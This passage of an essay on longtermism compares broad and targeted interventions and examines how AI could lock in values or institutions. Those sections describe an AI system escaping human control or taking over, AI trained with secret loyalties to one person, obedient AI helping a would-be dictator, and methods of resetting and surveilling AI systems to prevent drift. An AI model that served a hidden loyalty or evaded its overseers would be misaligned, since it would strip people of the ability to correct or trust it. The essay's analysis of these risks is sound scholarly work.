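These stories are persuasive about what would have been useless in 1500, but less so about what would have been useful. Science and economic growth led to vaccines, but also to nuclear weapons, and Gwern's investor would have contributed a little to both. Tomasik's list of peace, reflection, institutions and wisdom is less vulnerable to this objection, because these things would help people use any technology more safely.

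### What has changed since 1500

Toby Ord replied in *The Precipice* (2020) that comparisons with earlier centuries can mislead us. According to the EA Forum entry, he argues that most of today's existential risk comes from technologies that people have developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. We know what these technologies are, so targeted work on them should achieve much more than it could have in 1500. In the model, this means the chance of picking the right challenge is no longer close to zero.

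In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, Ord also identifies a more basic difference between preventing existential catastrophes and making smaller trajectory changes. An existential catastrophe could happen in our own time and would allow no recovery, so we can affect the value of the whole future by preventing an event in the near future. Someone who tries to prevent an engineered pandemic has to predict what biologists will be able to do in the next few decades, not how people will live in a million years. For most smaller trajectory changes, we also need to know which of their effects will last.

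Ord's reply doesn't apply to dangers that nobody has thought of yet. An expert in 1920 could have known everything about the risks of the day without anticipating nuclear weapons, and we may be in the same position with the risks of the next century. So his argument favours targeted work on the dangers we know about, but broad work may still be the best preparation for later ones.

Ord also estimates that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, so he thinks even people who disagree somewhat about their merits should favour targeted work.

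To see how strong this argument is, suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a kind of work brings the same amount of progress, and that broad work receives 10,000 times as much money as targeted work. An extra million dollars is then a 10,000 times smaller proportional increase for broad work. If doubling the targeted budget would make the future 0.1% better in expectation, doubling the broad budget would have to make it 1,000% better for the extra million to do as much good there. More schools, research and economic growth seem very unlikely to have such a large effect.

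But a donor doesn't have to spread money across all broad work. Most funding for broad work goes to things like ordinary schooling, and very little goes to teaching officials how to make accurate forecasts. Forecasting training could therefore be both broad and neglected, so Ord's comparison is a much stronger argument against funding economic growth than against funding forecasting.

### Developing one year faster

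Beckstead also tried to estimate the effect of one broad intervention, economic growth, on existential risk. In his calculation about nuclear war, reaching a safer world one year sooner cut the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸, which was worth 100 expected years.

Beckstead reasons that if a very long future is possible, humanity must be able to reach a state where the risk of destruction per century is extremely small. Very effective surveillance technology or political institutions might make this possible, and faster progress would produce them sooner. Faster progress might also help humanity reach a critical level of development before it runs out of the resources needed to get there.

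On these figures, speeding up development is a poor way to reduce risk. Ord guesses that a one-year advance takes about a year of everyone's labour. On Tarsney's deliberately pessimistic assumption about safety work, a tenth of that labour would cut the risk by one in a million, which is worth 10,000 years on Beckstead's figures. Targeted work would then do about 1,000 times as much good for the same effort.

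The comparison changes if the risk is higher. Beckstead's estimate includes only nuclear war, which he gives a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction over the century. Suppose instead that total existential risk is 10% a century, spread evenly over the years. Getting through the dangerous period a year sooner would then cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth 10 million years. Under Tarsney's pessimistic assumption about targeted work, speeding up would be about 100 times better.

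Even more importantly, Beckstead admits that someone else might find the opposite sign. In the interview with Wiblin, he separates two kinds of risk. Some accumulate for as long as we remain in a dangerous situation, such as having enough nuclear weapons for a devastating war, so moving through it faster reduces them. Others arise when we reach a particular stage of progress, for instance when a dangerous technology first appears. We have to go through that stage whatever our speed, and arriving sooner may leave us less time to prepare.

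The 10⁻⁸ estimate includes only the first kind. Suppose some future technology carries a one-off 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction. If having one less year to prepare raised this risk by one part in 100,000, the increase would be 10⁻⁸ and would cancel the whole benefit. We can't measure such a tiny change, so we can't use a calculation like this to determine whether the net effect is good or bad.

In 2017 Beckstead still thought faster growth was probably good. He found it plausible that people in growing economies are more peaceful and more willing to make sacrifices for fairness, and he cited Benjamin Friedman's book *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*. Wiblin was less sure, since tools that make people more productive also help those who do harm, deliberately or not. Life has improved a great deal since 1800, but nobody in 1800 had the means to drive humanity extinct.

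Beckstead also disagrees with the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues in *Stubborn Attachments* that we should maximize the sustainable rate of economic growth. Beckstead expects growth to level off eventually, so he thinks where civilization ends up matters much more than how quickly it gets there. He would accept something close to Cowen's view if "sustainable" included not destroying ourselves and managing dangerous new technologies well.

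### Factory farms and lives in rich countries

Beckstead concluded from ripple effects that reducing suffering on factory farms is "much less important in comparison with other things" than he had previously thought. According to GCRI, he said in an August 2013 lecture that animal suffering is important in its own right, but that animals don't make decisions that affect civilization in substantial ways. Helping them can therefore do much for the far future only by affecting people, for example by changing their values, slowing climate change or making food production more efficient.

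A cheap substitute for meat might do all three, and it could end the farming of some animals altogether. By 2017 Beckstead was working on grants at Open Philanthropy, and he told Wiblin that one of its science programme's largest bets was an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based alternatives to animal products.

Beckstead's other conclusion was that saving lives in poor countries "may have significantly smaller ripple effects" than saving and improving lives in rich ones, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He thought the two were about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, but wrote that it "now seems more plausible" to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important", other things being equal.

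An obvious objection is that this makes the importance of saving people depend on how useful they are to others. The rich are usually more productive because they were born in countries with better institutions and more capital. Saving them first would add to an advantage they have by luck, and might lead everyone to think that poor people's lives count for less. That would be bad even by Beckstead's own standards, since he thinks moral values are among the most important things we pass on.

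Beckstead compares only consequences. He doesn't claim that a rich person's life is worth more in itself or that we have stronger duties to the rich. This answers the charge that he values rich people more for their own sake, but not the objection that acting on the comparison would be unjust, because he leaves that question open.

The words "other things being equal" also matter because saving a life costs far more in a rich country. In Tarsney's comparison, $1 million bought about 10,000 years of healthy life in poor countries. If saving a life adds 50 healthy years, that is 200 lives, or $5,000 each. The US government will spend about $10 million to prevent one death. At that price, saving a life in the United States would have to do more than 2,000 times as much good as saving one in a poor country to be a better use of money, and Beckstead offers no reason to think the ripple effects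 are that much larger.

His argument that people in rich countries matter more for the far future because they speed up innovation also assumes that faster innovation is good for the far future, and he admits that it might not be. He was more careful in the lecture where, according to GCRI, he suggested that making someone in a rich country 10% happier might, on average, change technology, politics and the environment far more than doing the same for someone in a poor country, whether for better or for worse. If those larger effects were negative, the same reasoning would favour helping people in poor countries.

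Much of the productivity gap comes from where people live, and many workers can produce far more after moving from a poor country to a rich one. The gap therefore doesn't have to lead to the conclusion about saving lives either, because someone who wants larger ripple effects could try to let more people move. Later in 2013, Beckstead recommended looking into this.

### What Beckstead recommended later

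A philanthropist asked Beckstead and Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, what they would do if money were no constraint. In their answer, published in November 2013, they named five causes they would like to investigate first.

- *Immigration reform*: letting more people move from poor countries to rich ones with stronger political institutions.
- *Philanthropic infrastructure*: supporting groups such as charity evaluators, whose help would remain useful whichever causes turned out to be best.
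- *Better forecasting*: developing and testing ways to make predictions more accurate, including training and prediction markets.
- *Global catastrophic risk*: identifying and reducing specific threats of human extinction.
- *Research integrity*: making scientific research more reliable and easier for outsiders to assess.

Only the fourth is clearly targeted. Beckstead and Shulman said they would pursue the five at first mainly to find out how promising they were, so the list was not a final ranking.

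Beckstead and Shulman thought that concern for the far future should change how we choose between causes. People who focus on the short run will care most about health and the incomes of the poor, which money can improve most cheaply in developing countries. Beckstead and Shulman would give more weight to economic output, the quality of institutions and especially forecasting, because these affect how well humanity handles dangerous new technologies. In the comments, Shulman doubted that maximizing years of healthy life in the short run would come close to doing what is best in the long run.

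They were unusually interested in global catastrophic risk because it is so clearly connected to the far future. They also thought it was neglected. Apart from climate change, it received only about 0.1% of foundation spending, and little of that went to work that distinguished disasters that could permanently change humanity's prospects from other large disasters.

Beckstead returned to this distinction in an August 2015 essay. Leaving AI aside, he compared disasters that might kill everyone with those that might kill a large fraction of the world's population. He argued that the second group threatens humanity's long-run potential at least about as much as the first. For example, if the smaller disasters were 100 times as likely and each had a 1% chance of permanently preventing recovery, the two groups would be equally dangerous for the far future. He concluded that there is no clear case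 for limiting work on pandemics or nuclear weapons to scenarios that could cause extinction directly.

This makes it less important to predict exactly which disaster will happen. Someone who prepares only for a virus that could kill everyone has to guess what that virus would be like, whereas disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would help against many smaller outbreaks too. In early 2014 Beckstead also investigated whether disaster shelters could improve humanity's chances of recovering from a global catastrophe. Such work still aims at catastrophes but depends less on one particular scenario.

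By 2017 Beckstead had moved further towards targeted work. He told Wiblin that he had been waiting for better-informed people to give him a decisive argument that AI risks were less important than they seemed to him, but had not heard one. Like Ord, he also argued that broad work is more popular and therefore less neglected. Many people already want faster economic growth, for example, including everyone who wants their company to succeed.

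According to Beckstead, the choice between broad and targeted work depends partly on how well we think we understand the future. Targeted work makes more sense if we can reasonably anticipate some of the dangers, and broad work makes more sense if we can't prepare for anything that depends on technologies more than five or ten years away. He had become more confident that we can anticipate some dangers. Others' failure to persuade him otherwise is only moderate evidence, though, because they were mostly people he knew.

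In a talk for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, posted online in June 2021, Beckstead treated reducing existential risk as the key issue of our time. He added two restrictions that he had left for others to work out when he wrote the dissertation. His proposed version of longtermism strictly opposes evil actions in the name of the far future, and it asks a lot of the present generation without making the most extreme demands.

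Beckstead's apparent return to putting existential risk first is compatible with his 2013 argument that the size of the future doesn't by itself justify that priority. Existential risk may still come first because the risks are high, some of them are foreseeable, and few people work on them. These reasons could change. If governments spent a hundred times as much on preventing pandemics, for instance, the next dollar might be better spent on a smaller trajectory change.

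### Institutions as a broad lever

The strongest broad alternative may be to improve the institutions that make important decisions. Beckstead suggested in the 2017 interview that someone might prioritize well-functioning institutions in powerful countries over work on specific catastrophes, and called this a plausible view. Whether this view is right depends on how large the risks are, how much we can reduce them directly, and how likely a good future is if we avoid them.

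Improving institutions avoids some of the problems with promoting growth. Wiblin thought that better moral values are either good for the long run or make no difference, and Beckstead said the same could be true of greater wisdom, better predictions and more functional bureaucracies. Wiblin had also recommended promoting peace and wisdom alongside targeted work on existential risk in *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects* (2016).

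Bureaucracies seem a doubtful example, since a more efficient ministry can also run a war or a secret police force more efficiently. Rules that make officials publish their forecasts, or that let courts and voters correct a government's mistakes, are more likely to help than rules that only let the government act faster.

If many reforms like this can improve the far future, longtermism has much wider implications than the usual argument for reducing existential risk suggests. Greaves and Tarsney call this view expansive longtermism. It holds that there are many ways to improve the far future, that they determine the value of our options in nearly every choice, and that they will continue to do so for decades even if we invest heavily in the best ones. If only a few targeted projects can make a predictable difference, most decisions about schools or courts will still depend on their ordinary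 benefits. Greaves and Tarsney don't reach a firm conclusion about which view is right.

The washing-out hypothesis is less of a problem for institutional reform than it might seem, because a reform can affect the far future without lasting that long itself. A reform that helps people avoid a catastrophe has to last only until the danger arrives, while one that improves the future only while it is in force would have to survive for an enormously long time to do as much good as preventing extinction. Suppose a government sets up an independent office to check the safety of biological research, and in 2060 that office stops an experiment that would have caused a catastrophe. The office's effect on the far future will remain even if a later government abolishes it in 2070.

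## AI values and lock-in as trajectory changes

Muehlhauser replied to Beckstead's 2013 post that machine superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, is an unusually foreseeable source of lasting trajectory changes. He thought somebody would almost certainly build it eventually. If so, nearly everything we do for the far future has to work by influencing how that happens. Mosquito nets could still matter, but mainly if their ripple effects made the arrival of superintelligence go better. Someone had told Muehlhauser that buying nets would improve that arrival more than working on AI directly. He found that implausible, though he admitted that people understood ripple effects poorly.

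Muehlhauser at first predicted a superintelligent "singleton", a single agent that makes all the world's most important decisions. He deleted the word after a reader questioned it, and said his point didn't depend on it. His claim that our influence must pass through AI doesn't require a singleton, but it is harder to see why the result would be stable if many AI systems with different goals compete.

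In a comment that seems to date from 2014, Beckstead mentioned a recent talk in which he had recommended thinking of AI as a case of long-term "path dependence/lock in" rather than as a global catastrophic risk. Thinking of AI as a catastrophic risk, like a pandemic, naturally leads us to try to prevent a disaster, but path dependence also raises the question of which of several possible versions of AI the world will adopt, because it may be stuck with the first. Beckstead said this wasn't the main point of his talk, and he didn't argue for it in the comment.

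One of Beckstead's main reasons for favouring broad work was that we can rarely tell in advance which smaller trajectory changes will matter. That reason is weaker if AI, a foreseeable technology, will determine which values and institutions last, because people can then focus on AI.

Lock-in also makes washing out less of a problem, because a change only has to survive until something makes it permanent, rather than for millions of years unaided. In the earlier example of a good constitution, later events cancelled the effect of adopting it at a rate of about 0.003 a year, so the effect lasted about 330 years. If, 30 years from now, AI systems begin to enforce whatever constitution exists then, and nobody can change it afterwards, the effect has about a 91% chance of surviving until that point, after which it will last as long as civilization does. If the AI systems arrive in 1,000 years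 instead, the chance is only about 5%.

### How AI could keep a goal fixed

Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he listed this as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that he had only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel to support it. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman give a much fuller analysis in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

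Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the future locks in when our uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run drops sharply. By this definition, a feature can be locked in even if people are able to change it. For example, if a ruler designed a population that never wanted a different constitution, the constitution would be locked in because the people would never use their ability to change it. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has the drawback of treating a rash decision the same way as a view people have settled on after centuries of thought.

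The institution's first task is to preserve its goal. A written constitution records little of what its writers thought, and we can't ask them how it applies to technologies they never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that has discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. When a new dilemma came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it.

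Computers can store such a mind almost perfectly by keeping several copies of each digit and using the value that most copies share. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, that falls to about once in 100,000, and with eleven, to about once in 2 billion. This only works if the copies fail independently. A fire could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any it lost.

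The second task, known as the alignment problem, is to build AI systems that act on the goal. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' exactly, because founders might prefer a close match that never changes to a long line of human successors whose values each differ a little from the last.

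Even a well-aligned AI might change as it learns, as people do. To prevent this, the institution could regularly restore its systems to earlier versions. It could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or give several copies the same question with the evidence in different orders and check whether they agree. A very cautious institution could forbid any philosophy that might change its systems' judgement, or even halt technological progress.

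Finally, the institution would have to survive other threats. Foreign armies, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of leaders have ended many regimes. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, fell after 12. An institution that already dominated the world, with loyal AI systems running its army, police and economy, would be much less exposed to these threats. It could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so using that much computing to watch each person would have cost about $88,000 per person a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so such surveillance could eventually become cheap.

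| Task | What engineering can already do | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the goal | Copy data, correct random errors and keep copies far apart | A stored mind can capture what the founders meant |
| Build AI that pursues it | Test how systems behave and partly inspect how they work | Someone solves alignment for human-level AI |
| Prevent drift | Restore old versions and compare copies | Testing will catch changes that affect many copies in the same way |
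| Survive natural disasters | Spread equipment around the world and store energy | The institution can eventually leave the Earth |
| Defeat opponents | Automate some surveillance and security | One institution already dominates, and no powerful aliens arrive |

Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their arguments about preserving the goal and resisting disruption, but less sure about alignment and drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But their argument about opponents is strong only if the institution is already dominant. How an institution would come to dominate the world is a political question that error correction doesn't help answer.

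### Value lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses "value lock-in" for an event that causes one value system, or one set of value systems, to persist for an extremely long time. One of his examples is China, where many schools of philosophy competed for centuries before the Qin dynasty unified the country in 221 BC. The Qin favoured the Legalists, who believed in strict laws and harsh punishments, and tried to suppress the other schools. The dynasty collapsed within about fifteen years, and the Han dynasty that followed eventually made Confucianism its official philosophy. Confucianism remained at the centre of Chinese government for much of the next two thousand years.

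Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, with mixed results. The Qin failed quickly, and even Confucianism lost its official position in the early twentieth century. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) discusses why the next attempt might last. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always ends up in one slot.

Past rulers died, and they couldn't choose what the next generation would believe. MacAskill thinks AGI could remove both limits. It might speed up medical research so much that people stop ageing, and designers will be able to choose the goals of new AI systems. A dictator might then need no secret police, because every citizen would sincerely support him. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no later evidence would change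 his mind.

MacAskill asks us to imagine that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy might look after its own interests and come into conflict with the others. They also report an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if they didn't age, since most lose power in other ways. Long life alone would do little to keep a ruler in power, so he would also need loyal AI systems to protect him from rivals and rebels.

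Values might also last without a single ruler. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims it first can keep it. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies we can reach. The rules for dividing up space could then affect the balance of power for billions of years, even if the people who wrote them only meant to settle a property dispute.

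A group could achieve all this in stages. Suppose a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten stages, the government would have lasted more than 10,000 years.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has only a 35% chance of completing ten stages and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the first stage has a 10% risk of failure and the risk halves at each later stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. So each stage has to be safer than the one before, as well as longer.

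MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain that value is, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction will come from things other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humans. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, reducing the variance by a third would be like learning that the chance of the good outcome is about 79%, or about 21%. That would be a large change, but much would still be undecided. The estimate is MacAskill's own judgement and isn't derived from a model.

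### How an obedient AI could leave a poor future

People often describe the danger of advanced AI as a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and perhaps kill everyone. If engineers avoid this, and the first superintelligence does exactly what its operators tell it, the future then depends on who the operators are and what they want.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill explains how a company or government project building AI could end up ruling the world without planning to. Its managers have to decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the obvious answer is that the project's own board has the final say. If the AI soon does nearly all the economically valuable work, the board controls most of the world's power and can choose whether to give any of it back.

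Even past dictators needed soldiers, tax collectors and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A ruler with obedient machines in those roles could ignore everyone else. MacAskill also thinks the people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. A ruler like that could produce a far worse future than an ordinary person with the same power.

Decent operators could also cause harm, for example by treating digital minds as property without asking whether they can suffer. Some methods for keeping AI loyal would be cruel if the systems are conscious. Finnveden and colleagues discuss resetting systems to earlier versions and putting copies through long series of stressful tests, and warn that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. Trying to make good values permanent could therefore mean mistreating enormous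 numbers of beings.

People might also stop improving their moral views. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, a society that designed its children and its AI systems to share its present values would lose its best source of criticism. This could happen without a tyrant, since each parent and company could just pass on what they sincerely believed.

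A world like this would count as survival in MacAskill's *S* × *F* model if enough of the future's value remained, but *F* would be low. MacAskill therefore wants researchers to work on whether an AI's goals are good, which he calls value-alignment, as well as on corrigibility and control. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, and control measures limit the harm an AI can do even if its goals are bad.

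These aims can conflict. An AI that obeys every order will help a general overthrow the government if he orders it to. If it refuses, it has to act on some standard other than its operator's wishes, and a mistake in that standard may be hard to correct. A reasonable compromise is to have the AI refuse a few clearly dangerous requests, such as help with a coup, but still let people retrain it or switch it off. That compromise fails if the people retraining it are planning the coup, so more than one group would have to approve any retraining.

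MacAskill returned to the subject in a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. A system's character is roughly how it tends to behave and what it seems to care about. Developers shape it when they train the system, so they are already making the kind of choices that Beckstead thought could matter most. We don't know how much the character of today's systems will influence later ones. Developers can retrain or replace a system within months, so its character will have a lasting effect only if its successors inherit it or if it influences a decision that is hard to reverse.

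### What MacAskill proposes

*How to Make the Future Better* lists many possible actions. Some would delay decisions that are hard to reverse, and others would improve those decisions.

To prevent coups, MacAskill suggests building AI systems that follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Developers would have to test for secret loyalties, since someone could train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. Governments could also buy military AI from several companies, so that no single supplier controls the whole army.

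Another proposal is to give important new laws and institutions an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because the dead shouldn't bind the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its founders began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks this approach would suit questions we aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and who should own resources in space.

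MacAskill also suggests restricting claims to resources in space for now. A company or country that captured even a small part of the Sun's output could outgrow all its rivals without fighting a war. A new treaty could make ownership of anything beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks negotiators might accept this with little resistance, because most of them consider the issue remote.

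MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is to slow the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. One way is for a single country to get far enough ahead that it can pause without losing its lead. It could persuade its rivals to accept this by promising them a share of the benefits. He argues that the promise would be in the leader's interest, since 80% of very large benefits is much better than an 80% chance of all of them.

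A large lead in AI makes it easier for one country to dominate everyone else. MacAskill recognizes this and prefers plans that divide power within the leading country or among a coalition of democracies. But dividing power may make it harder to slow AI development, because more groups have to agree to wait. Which danger is worse depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve and how trustworthy the leaders are, both of which are unknown.

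MacAskill says that he hasn't examined these ideas in depth, and that many will probably turn out to be misguided or even harmful. The ideas show that people can think of specific smaller trajectory changes to aim at, which Beckstead found difficult in 2013, but not that any of these proposals would work.

### Whether preventing an AI takeover comes first

One objection is that none of this will matter if AI systems escape human control. Finnveden and colleagues agree that if AGI spreads widely before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. If humans then lost control, any earlier work on rules for distant galaxies would be useless. The objection is weaker against proposals that also make an AI takeover less likely, such as slowing the intelligence explosion.

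MacAskill replies that an AI takeover differs from ordinary extinction because AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build a civilization of their own. We therefore have to judge that their civilization would be worse than ours. If we can make that judgement, he sees no strong reason why we can't also judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China.

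This reply shows that people who worry about AI takeover already accept that some events can predictably affect the quality of the far future. But it is easier to compare human control with AI control than to rank two human governments over a million years. We have some reason to expect people to care about happiness and friendship, and much less reason to expect it of a machine with an arbitrary goal. MacAskill answers that futures under human control probably also vary greatly in value, which would make the choice between them important but wouldn't show which one to choose.

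MacAskill also estimates the chance that another civilization would replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives aliens about an even chance of settling our part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply about a one in four chance that the region would stay empty. If the replacements would do as well as we would, preventing extinction is worth roughly 75% less. This fourfold reduction matters, but it is small compared with the other uncertainties in these calculations.

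In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction. They suppose that $1 billion of carefully chosen work on AI would remove 1% of that risk, lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Even if only 10¹⁴ people will ever live after us, each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on mosquito nets saves about 0.025 lives.

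Greaves and MacAskill's estimate covers both AI takeover and a dictator who uses AI to rule forever, but not smaller trajectory changes. If work on a smaller change cost the same and were just as likely to succeed, but prevented a loss only a hundredth as large, each $100 would save the equivalent of one life. That is 40 times as cost-effective as mosquito nets, but only a hundredth as cost-effective as preventing the catastrophe. To compete with work on preventing takeover, the smaller change would have to be about 100 times easier to bring about. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard evidence for estimates like theirs, so we can use the comparison only to identify what we would need to find out.

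### Whether anyone will fix values for good

Lock-in might never happen, even if it is possible. Perhaps few people would build an institution that they could never change. Rival powers might also prevent any one group from becoming dominant. The EA Forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's “Better Futures”* calls MacAskill's central argument surprisingly robust but criticizes "excessive speculation" about how the future will go.

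Finnveden and colleagues give a general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one at some point. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of lock-in within 1,000 years is 63%. But lock-in could still be too far off for us to affect. At 1 in a million a year, the chance of it happening within the next century is only about 1 in 10,000.

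The case for lock-in *this century* therefore has to rest on what people will want during the transition to AGI. If technology starts changing much faster, leaders may fear losing power within a few years and demand more surveillance and stronger central control. Once these are in place, they may be easy to keep. People who expect to live for centuries would also have selfish reasons to protect their position. Many find this argument plausible, but it depends on AGI arriving soon and causing very rapid change, and both are forecasts about events without a close precedent.

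Someone who accepts Beckstead's reasoning about small chances of very large benefits can think lock-in is unlikely and still favor trying to influence it. But the less likely lock-in is, the more the case for trying depends on that reasoning.

### Making the wrong values permanent

People who try to secure good values may be wrong about which values are good, and so risk "baking in errors we can't yet see", in the words of the summary of MacAskill's 2026 interview. Keeping everything open isn't stable, because a later group may fix its own values for good if nobody prevents it. To keep a choice open for a very long time, people may have to make some rules permanent, such as a ban on seizing total power.

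Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that a good institution might resist all changes except those made through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is much better than fixing a detailed moral code, but someone still has to decide what counts as reflection, and citizens who can design new voters can determine the result of any later vote.

The tests for drift have a similar problem, because they can mistake moral progress for drift. One test is to give an earlier version of an AI a faithful summary of what the newer version has concluded after learning a great deal. If the earlier version is confident that the newer one has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the institution concludes that the newer one has drifted. Suppose we had applied this test to a digital copy of a slave owner from 1750, and after centuries of study the copy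 had concluded that slavery is a terrible crime. The original would have heard a fair summary, been certain that his later self had been corrupted, and reset him.

So the test can detect that values have changed, but not whether they have improved. A society sure of its values might welcome such a test, but one that suspects it is making mistakes as serious as slavery, as ours may be, should want its descendants to be able to overrule it. This is a strong reason to prefer the proposals that delay permanent decisions over those that try to make them now. *Against Maxipok* lists influencing whether and when lock-in happens, as well as what gets locked in.

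Delay also has a drawback, because unless everyone waits, the people most willing to wait lose influence to those least willing. For example, if only careful countries put expiry dates on their AI-enforced laws, the permanent laws will all come from less careful countries.

### What later authors took from Beckstead

All this work resembles Beckstead's argument, but only some of it demonstrably draws on him. The clearest example is Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which cites his 2013 thesis as a precedent for its argument. The EA Forum entry on trajectory change also draws on him directly.

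The link to *AGI and Lock-in* is weaker. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Beckstead's 2014 work on whether people could settle other solar systems, but they apparently don't cite him for the idea of a trajectory change. Shulman knew Beckstead's views well because they had worked together on what philanthropists should fund, but we can't tell from that where the analysis of lock-in came from. Other likely sources include Riedel's notes and Bostrom's work on superintelligence.

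MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* takes its definition of lock-in, and its account of how AI could enforce a constitution, from Finnveden and colleagues. Beckstead had suggested thinking of AI as a case of lock-in about a decade earlier, but he had not explained how the lock would work. The essay's bibliography doesn't list Beckstead, though it is reasonable to suspect some influence, since MacAskill and Greaves had cited his 2013 thesis four years before the essay and MacAskill also uses the term "trajectory change" in *What We Owe the Future*.
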